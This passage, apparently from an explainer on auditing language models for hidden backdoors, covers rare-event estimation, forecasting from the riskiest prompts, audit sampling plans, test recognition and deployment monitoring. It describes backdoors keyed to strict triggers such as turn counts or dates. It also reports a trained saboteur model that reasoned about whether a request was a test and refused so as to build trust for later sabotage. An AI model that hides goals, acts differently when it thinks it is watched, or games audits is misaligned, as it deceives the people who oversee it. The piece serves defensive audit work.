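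Wu and Hilton found that both approaches beat random sampling and that importance sampling did better overall. But in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that the search behind importance sampling often finds no failing input for the rarest outputs, so the estimate is zero. An auditor could easily mistake that for evidence of safety. The method that recombines internal activity avoids zeros but tends to overestimate the probability, which may be the better error in an audit of catastrophic risks.

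Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If the model's internal score for the output has to pass levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K, the probability is

P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(L_K | L_(K−1)).

Six steps with a probability of one in ten each have a combined probability of one in a million, and a few hundred samples per step are enough for a rough estimate. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method was more accurate than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model.

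### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies whole prompts and larger models. It measures each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that one reply to it shows the bad behaviour. Even prompts that the model normally refuses can have a small but nonzero p. The riskiest prompt in a large deployment will usually have a higher p than the riskiest in a small test, and the method forecasts how much higher.

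It converts each probability into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p) and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(1/n) = aψ_n + b,

where ψ_n is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, and a and b are constants. In practice, the exponent of p shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3, so the forecast is 10⁻²·²⁵ (0.56%) for one prompt in 10,000 and about 2% for one in 100,000.

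Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, among other behaviours. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts. They caution that ten prompts are few to base a forecast on, and that the test set may not reach the extreme tail.

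### Why a sharp threshold breaks the trend

A strict trigger produces no trend for these methods to extrapolate. In the example above, suppose that one prompt in 10,000 also contains a trigger that activates a backdoor 99% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt and showing only the model's ordinary weaknesses. In that case, the forecast for 100,000 prompts is still 2%, but those prompts will almost certainly include some that activate the backdoor with 99% probability.

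Step-by-step estimation has the same weakness. If having two of a trigger's three features does not change the model's score, there is no intermediate level between normal behaviour and failure. Recombining internal activity can also fail, because it uses only activity that ordinary inputs have produced.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Its measured failure rate would be flat in every year up to 2031. The ninth-turn backdoors were almost as abrupt. By contrast, open-weight models became less safe over many turns with a persistent user, and an auditor could reasonably extrapolate from that decline.

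Some newer methods estimate only how often a known prompt leads to a bad reply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for probabilities near one in 10,000 with 500 samples, by sampling from a less safe version of the model and reweighting the results. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model with a less safe version, measure failures where they are common and extrapolate back to the original. For Qwen 3 4B, this took up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling, but they note that the trend might not hold elsewhere. If the prompt lacks the trigger, even an accurate estimate gives no information about the backdoor.

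An estimate across prompts also depends on where the prompts come from. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often 12 models would use excessive resources and found that the rates varied substantially with the prompt distribution. An auditor should report the prompt distribution with any such estimate.

### Three ways to spend 10,000 replies

An auditor who can afford 10,000 model replies could use 10,000 separate prompts or 500 conversations of 20 turns. A third plan divides the budget:

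- 3,000 replies to natural one-turn prompts;
- 3,000 replies to one-turn prompts that each contain six of 30 listed features, chosen at random;
- 2,000 replies in 100 live conversations of 20 turns, with a different listed feature in each user message and the features in random order;
- 1,000 replies in a turn sweep, with 20 ready-made histories for every turn from 1 to 50;
- 1,000 replies in a length sweep, with two inputs at every 20-token step up to 10,000 tokens.

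The table gives each plan's chance of satisfying a trigger at least once if each listed feature appears independently in 2% of natural messages, one-turn prompts stay under 1,000 tokens, and each turn of a natural conversation adds about 200 tokens.

| Trigger | 10,000 prompts | 500 conversations | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted word found in 1 message in 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Unlisted setting found in 1 conversation in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 39% | 95% |
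| Three listed features in one message | 8% | 8% | over 99.9% |
| Five listed features in one message | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 12% |
| Two listed features in a set order, in separate messages | 0 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Three listed features in a set order, in separate messages | 0 | 97% | 99% |
| Turn 9 or later | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Turn 40 or later | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Length within a 20-token band near 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
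| Turn 60 or later | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The separate prompts are best for rare settings that stay the same throughout a conversation, such as unusual system instructions, because they test 10,000 settings instead of 500. They cannot reach triggers that need a second message. The long conversations reach many order triggers, but the figures probably overstate how many they would reach in natural traffic, where people seldom move between unrelated subjects. If users never change language within a conversation, for example, only about ten of the 500 conversations will be in a language with a 2% share.

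The mixture covers many more kinds of trigger but is less likely to include a rare word that nobody listed. It can also catch backdoors that don't activate every time. Any three listed features occur together in about 15 of the one-turn prompts. If a backdoor triggered by those features activates half the time and the grader catches 90% of cases, the chance of missing it is about 0.1%. The length sweep is less reliable because it has only two tests for each narrow band. If a trigger responds to one band and activates 40% of the time, those tests have only a 64% chance of finding it.

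The turn sweep can also cover repetition. If each of the 20 histories repeats its own ten candidate words in every user message, the same 1,000 replies test 200 words at every count from 1 to 50. But the audited model did not write the earlier replies in these histories, so the sweep may miss triggers that depend on the model's own wording. The 100 live conversations might reveal those triggers.

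The 10,000 prompts and the 500 conversations produce the same number of replies, but the conversations require more computation. If half the tokens in each exchange come from the user, the model processes about 1 million input tokens for the prompts and about 20 million for the conversations, because each new reply depends on everything before it. Software that stores earlier computations can avoid most of the extra work.

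### When a test looks like a test

Prompts with six listed features and histories full of filler are likely to look artificial. Models can often spot such inputs, as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did with conventional evaluations. If a model misbehaves only when it believes its situation is real, that belief is also part of the trigger.

Suppose the model recognises 95% of the constructed prompts as tests and behaves well on those. Of the roughly 15 prompts that contain a given three-feature trigger, fewer than one on average will seem real to it, so the chance of seeing the hidden behaviour falls from over 99.9% to about 52%. If the model recognises every constructed prompt as a test, the chance is zero, even though the feature coverage is the same.

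Treutlein and colleagues did not train any of their saboteurs to notice evaluations, and they name this as a gap in their test. Even so, when one saboteur received an unauthorised request to release another AI model, its written reasoning covered whether the request was real or a test, and included the point that refusing might build trust for later sabotage. The saboteur then refused. Without the reasoning, which stated the hidden goal, the refusal would have looked like good behaviour.

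An auditor can measure how well a model recognises tests by asking it to tell test inputs from real conversations, as OpenAI did. If one part of the audit stands out as a test, the auditor can start from real transcripts and add only the missing features. A long coding session in Spanish with one inserted medical question will probably seem more natural than a short prompt containing six unrelated features. The auditor can also run the same combination in a plain and a realistic version to see whether realism changes the model's behaviour. A low recognition rate is only weak reassurance, because the model's answer about whether an input is a test may not match what affects its behaviour.

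### Monitoring in use

Real users create conditions that auditors did not think to test, and their conversations are at least as realistic as any test. In a service with a million conversations a day, a trigger that occurs once in a million conversations has a 95% chance of appearing within three days. To learn from this, the developer has to record enough of the conversation to reconstruct the condition, including the turn number, the total length, the files, the system instructions and the model's earlier replies.

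Developers can use monitoring to find gaps in an audit before anything goes wrong. They can compare conditions in real use with those in the audit and add the missing ones to the next test set. For example, if users hold conversations of 120 turns and the audit stopped at 50, the developer can add longer conversations.

The Good–Turing method, a standard statistical technique, estimates the size of such gaps in advance. If 150 of 10,000 natural test prompts each have a pattern of listed features that no other test prompt shares, about 1.5% of new prompts from the same source will have a pattern the test never contained. A service that receives a million similar prompts a day would get about 15,000 of these daily. Most will be harmless, but the audit provides no direct evidence about them.

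Jones and colleagues also suggest using their forecasts during deployment. The highest elicitation probability so far would show how close the model has come to a bad behaviour, and new traffic would keep correcting the forecast. This could give early warning of a gradual problem. With a strict trigger, there may be no warning before the first failure, and monitoring will miss that failure if the reply looks normal.

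### What an audit report should state

"No hidden behaviour found in 10,000 tests" would be true of all three plans above, although they reach very different triggers. A useful report also gives the following details:

- Factors varied: every feature and value on the auditor's list, the source of the inputs, and whatever stayed fixed, such as the system instructions.
- t-way coverage: the share of feature combinations in the tests, for each t, with a separate figure for combinations in which all t features are present.
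- Greatest number of turns: one figure for conversations in which the audited model wrote every reply and another for ready-made histories. In the mixture, these are 20 and 50.
- Range of lengths: the shortest and longest complete inputs in tokens, including system instructions, and the size of the steps between them.
- Detection rate on planted behaviours: results for each kind of trigger, with the number of models, the margin of error and the number of false alarms on clean models.

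Coverage needs the separate figure because a high percentage can hide the absence of combinations that activate triggers. The 3,000 six-feature prompts in the mixture have a four-way coverage of about 98.8%, counting every pattern of present and absent features. But about 19% of the possible sets of four features never occur together in any of those prompts, so a strict trigger that needs one of those sets would never activate.
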